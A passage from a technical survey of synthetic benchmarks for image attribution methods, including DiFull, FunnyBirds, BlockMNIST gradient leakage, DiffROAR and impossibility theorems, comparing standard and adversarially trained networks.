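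Their solution, DiFull, changes the network. According to Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, each picture in the grid gets its own model head, and no information passes between pictures. Any score outside the right picture is then an error, whatever the network has learned. An extended version of the work, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), tests each method on 2,000 maps and puts a second picture of the target class in the opposite corner. That picture can't affect the output, but some methods highlight it anyway. Grad-CAM can do this because it gives each feature a single weight for the whole image, so a feature that supports "dog" in one corner can also be highlighted in a corner that has no connection to the output.

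DiFull's wiring doesn't depend on the weights, so the regions that can't affect the score are the same in a standard and a robust network. Few tests in the literature are equally fair to both. But DiFull can only prove a map wrong. The plain gradient is exactly zero wherever there is no connection, so it passes on every model, and the test gives no information about how a method divides the score within the connected picture. The ordinary grid test gives more information about that but is less fair, since robust models are less confident and fewer of their pictures would qualify.

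*AttributionLab* designs the network as well as the data, so the correct scores inside the relevant region follow from the design. It warns that testing only on designed networks might be biased, because trained networks may work differently.

### Objects with removable parts

FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, makes it possible to measure the second kind of ground truth in a trained network. It consists of rendered cartoon birds in 50 classes, and the combination of parts such as beak, wings, feet and tail determines the class. Because a computer draws the birds, it can redraw one without its wings and show the real background behind them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is nothing unusual for the network. The true importance of part $j$ is the change in the model's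 output when the part disappears:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

This is a removal test without most of the distribution shift. The importance of each part is measured on the model itself, so it remains valid if adversarial training changes what the model uses. If a robust model ignores the beak, $g_j$ for the beak is close to zero, and a map is correct to leave it out. Comparing the shares of the parts, or correlating them with the map's scores, would also avoid most of the effect of the robust model's lower confidence.

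Removing one part at a time is still only one definition of importance. If a model can recognise a bird by either its beak or its wings, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. The FunnyBirds score partly allows for this by averaging three quantities, which *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* summarises as whether the map captures the necessary parts, whether its scores correlate with the changes in output, and whether it marks the right parts when the target class changes.

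Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, time series that trace a silhouette's outline, and tables of numbers. In the tables, each of three features takes one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and an intervention lowers one feature by a single step. The altered input could always have occurred in training. Some of their results for similarity are below. Similarity is the overlap between the map and the true importance, and 1 is a perfect match.

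| Method | Silhouettes | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.560 |

The gradient's near-perfect result on tabular data is less impressive than it looks, because the ground truth in this test is almost the gradient itself. Lowering a feature by one hundredth changes the output by about one hundredth of the partial derivative. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP instead estimate the effect of moving a feature all the way from a baseline. If the test had set features to zero, the ranking of the methods could easily have changed.

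On silhouettes, the best method depended on the measure, even though the right answer was known. LIME had the lowest similarity but scored highest (0.93) on a second measure, which tests whether important pixels outrank randomly chosen ones. KernelSHAP was second with 0.85, and the plain gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored whole regions of the image, which separates the bird from the background, but they assigned the wrong amounts of importance to the parts of the bird.

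### BlockMNIST and gradient leakage

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) made the most direct comparison of standard and robust models. Each of its BlockMNIST images consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern of lines. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the null block left nearly all predictions the same.

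The standard networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradients marked places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. These networks' gradient maps highlighted only the digit. Results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits at once.

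They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified case. In its smallest version, an image has ten inputs. One of the first five equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and all the others are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that a classifier with the largest possible margin has equally large gradients on all five places where the signal can occur, and none on the other five. Earlier theory implies that standard training ends at a maximum-margin classifier if it converges. Near the data, this one simply adds up the five inputs, apart from a constant factor:

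$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

For adversarial training they have only a conjecture, which involves a classifier of the form

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\max(0,\, 3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\, -3x_i - 1)\big]$$

If the signal is $x_1 = 1$, the gradient of $f$ is 1 at all five places, and the gradient of $g$ is 3 at the first place and 0 elsewhere. The reason is that $g$ ignores any input smaller than one third. This also makes it robust. An adversary who can change each input by 0.35 lowers $f$ from 1 to $-0.75$, which flips the prediction, but lowers $g$ only from 2 to 0.75. In experiments with this bound, the gradients of adversarially trained networks did concentrate on the signal. (The conjecture itself, that $g$ is optimal for bounds near 0.5, can't be right with ten inputs, since an attack of that size would fool $g$. Raising the threshold to one half would fix this without moving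 the gradient.)

Shah and colleagues conclude that standard gradients violate the assumption that larger gradients mark more relevant inputs, and that robust gradients satisfy it reasonably well. They are right that standard gradients could mislead users, since someone who saw the null block highlighted would probably think its pattern of lines had influenced the prediction. But the gradient of $f$ is exact. The classifier does respond to a change in $x_2$, because the signal could have been there. The attribution method worked equally well on both models. Adversarial training changed the model so that its sensitivity coincides with the location of the evidence.

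The null block may be relevant even to the standard networks. Zhou and colleagues' point about missing watermarks applies here, since a block without a digit is evidence that the digit is in the other one. Blanking the null block can't rule this out, because a blank block has no digit in it either.

Like plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all marked the null block in standard networks. In robust networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation did, and only on one architecture. These methods work so differently that the most likely explanation for their shared change is a change in the model. Srinivas and colleagues also found evidence for this without using saliency maps. They added a letter "A" to digit images as a distraction and put noise on either the letter or the digit. A standard network tolerated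 noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

### Later tests of leakage

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) reproduced the leakage with Integrated Gradients. They measured it as the average Euclidean length of the scores in the null block.

| Training | Leakage (lower is better) | Accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
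|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, multi-step attack | 2.313 | 99.0% | 28.1% |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 3.461 | 94.6% | 21.1% |

They conclude that robustness isn't enough to suppress leakage. The last row supports this, since the gradient penalty made the network much more robust but hardly reduced the leakage. The original claim therefore seems to hold for multi-step adversarial training but not for every way of making a model robust. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also found substantial leakage in an accurate standard network, and reduced it by correcting the network directly.

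But Yang and colleagues' measure depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit of the standard network by 1.6 would lower its leakage from 3.657 to about 2.29, below that of the adversarially trained network, without changing any prediction. In their appendix, Shah and colleagues instead measured the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that lie in the null block, which rescaling can't change. This fraction was still much larger for standard networks.

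### DiffROAR on ordinary images

To see whether the pattern extends beyond BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues developed DiffROAR, a variant of ROAR. It keeps only the top-ranked fraction $k$ of each image's values, trains a new network on what remains and measures its accuracy. It then does the same with the bottom-ranked fraction and subtracts:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

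A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the values ranked as unimportant are more useful for classification than those ranked as important.

Standard ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below about 40%. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive scores, which rose with the perturbation bound used in training. With $k = 20\%$ on CIFAR-10, three other standard architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and their robust versions scored about 15. But on photographs of house numbers, the gradients of a simple standard network also had positive scores, though the robust version scored higher. A ranking that took the signs of the gradient and the input into account did better for small $k$, so ignoring signs caused part of the standard ResNets' failure.

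These differences are large and fairly consistent, but they concern the first kind of ground truth. DiffROAR measures where a *new* network can find information about the label, and Shah and colleagues say its major limitation is the assumption that this network learns the same features as the original. If a standard model relies on fragile patterns that a retrained network would not use, a faithful map of those patterns can get a poor score. The shape of the mask can also reveal the class, as Rong and colleagues found for ROAR. This might help robust models in particular, since their gradients often trace the object, so the remaining pixels would show its outline.

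Dropping the retraining would bring the test closer to the original model. When Shah and colleagues tried this, the ResNets showed the same pattern, but with simpler networks, both the standard and the robust models passed. They attribute the inconsistency to distribution shift.

### What a map cannot imply

All these benchmarks check whether the scores are in the right place. Users often infer more from the scores, for instance that the output would rise if a feature with a positive score increased. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that such inferences do not hold in general for linear methods that satisfy completeness, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

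Completeness alone is enough to show the problem when there is only one feature, because that feature's score must then equal the whole change in output. Take the input $x = 1$, the baseline 0 and three models:

| Model | Score of the feature | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x) = x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $f_2(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 |
| $f_3(x) = x^2 - x$ | 0 | 1 |

The first two models get the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Anyone who sees only the score has to give the same answer for both models, and will be wrong about one. The third model gets a score of zero although its output changes with the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such pairs, and that their behaviour near the input can differ by any amount.

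The theorems concern what a map guarantees, and real networks aren't chosen as counterexamples, so a complete method may still be a good guide for a model that is close to linear between the baseline and the image. Adversarial training can make a model more nearly linear close to the image, but a black baseline lies far outside the perturbation bound, so there is little reason to expect robust models to avoid the problem. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gets the slope right in all three cases but fails for larger changes to the input.

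In practice, this means stating the question precisely before choosing a method. "Is this pixel important?" has no single answer. A tester can answer "Would this model's prediction change if the snow behind the wolf were grass?" by changing the background in a sample of photographs and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues work through one such task, detecting spurious features. With a question this specific, the tester can also measure whether a saliency map helps to answer it with fewer runs of the model. The tester can ask the same question about a standard and a robust model, and each has its own correct answer.

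### From toy data to photographs

Success on synthetic tests with cartoon birds or stacked digits may not carry over to photographs. A photograph has no list of removable parts, and its features overlap and depend on one another in ways no one designed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their benchmarks as complementary to evaluation in real applications.

Failure is more informative, because one clear counterexample refutes the claim that a method can be trusted on every model. If a method highlights a picture that has no connection to the output, a user can't assume that its highlights on an X-ray are connected to the diagnosis. But failures don't necessarily generalize either. KernelSHAP had a similarity of only 0.007 on the time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this partly to the method treating every time step as a separate feature, and possibly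 to their choice of background data. The result is a reason to avoid this configuration, but it is only weak evidence about how KernelSHAP performs on photographs.

Leakage on BlockMNIST disappeared when the digit was always in the same place, so it should matter more for photographs in which the object can be anywhere than for passport pictures or aligned medical scans.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a test that is more realistic than one on toy data because it uses the developers' own images. Before interpreting the actual model, developers plant a known feature, such as a watermark, in these images, reassign the labels, train a network of the same architecture and check whether the attribution method they plan to use finds the feature. Someone choosing between standard and adversarial training can run the test once with each, using a feature that both networks demonstrably learn. If the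 method finds the feature in the robust network but misses it in the standard one, its maps of the standard network deserve less trust, at least for features of that kind.
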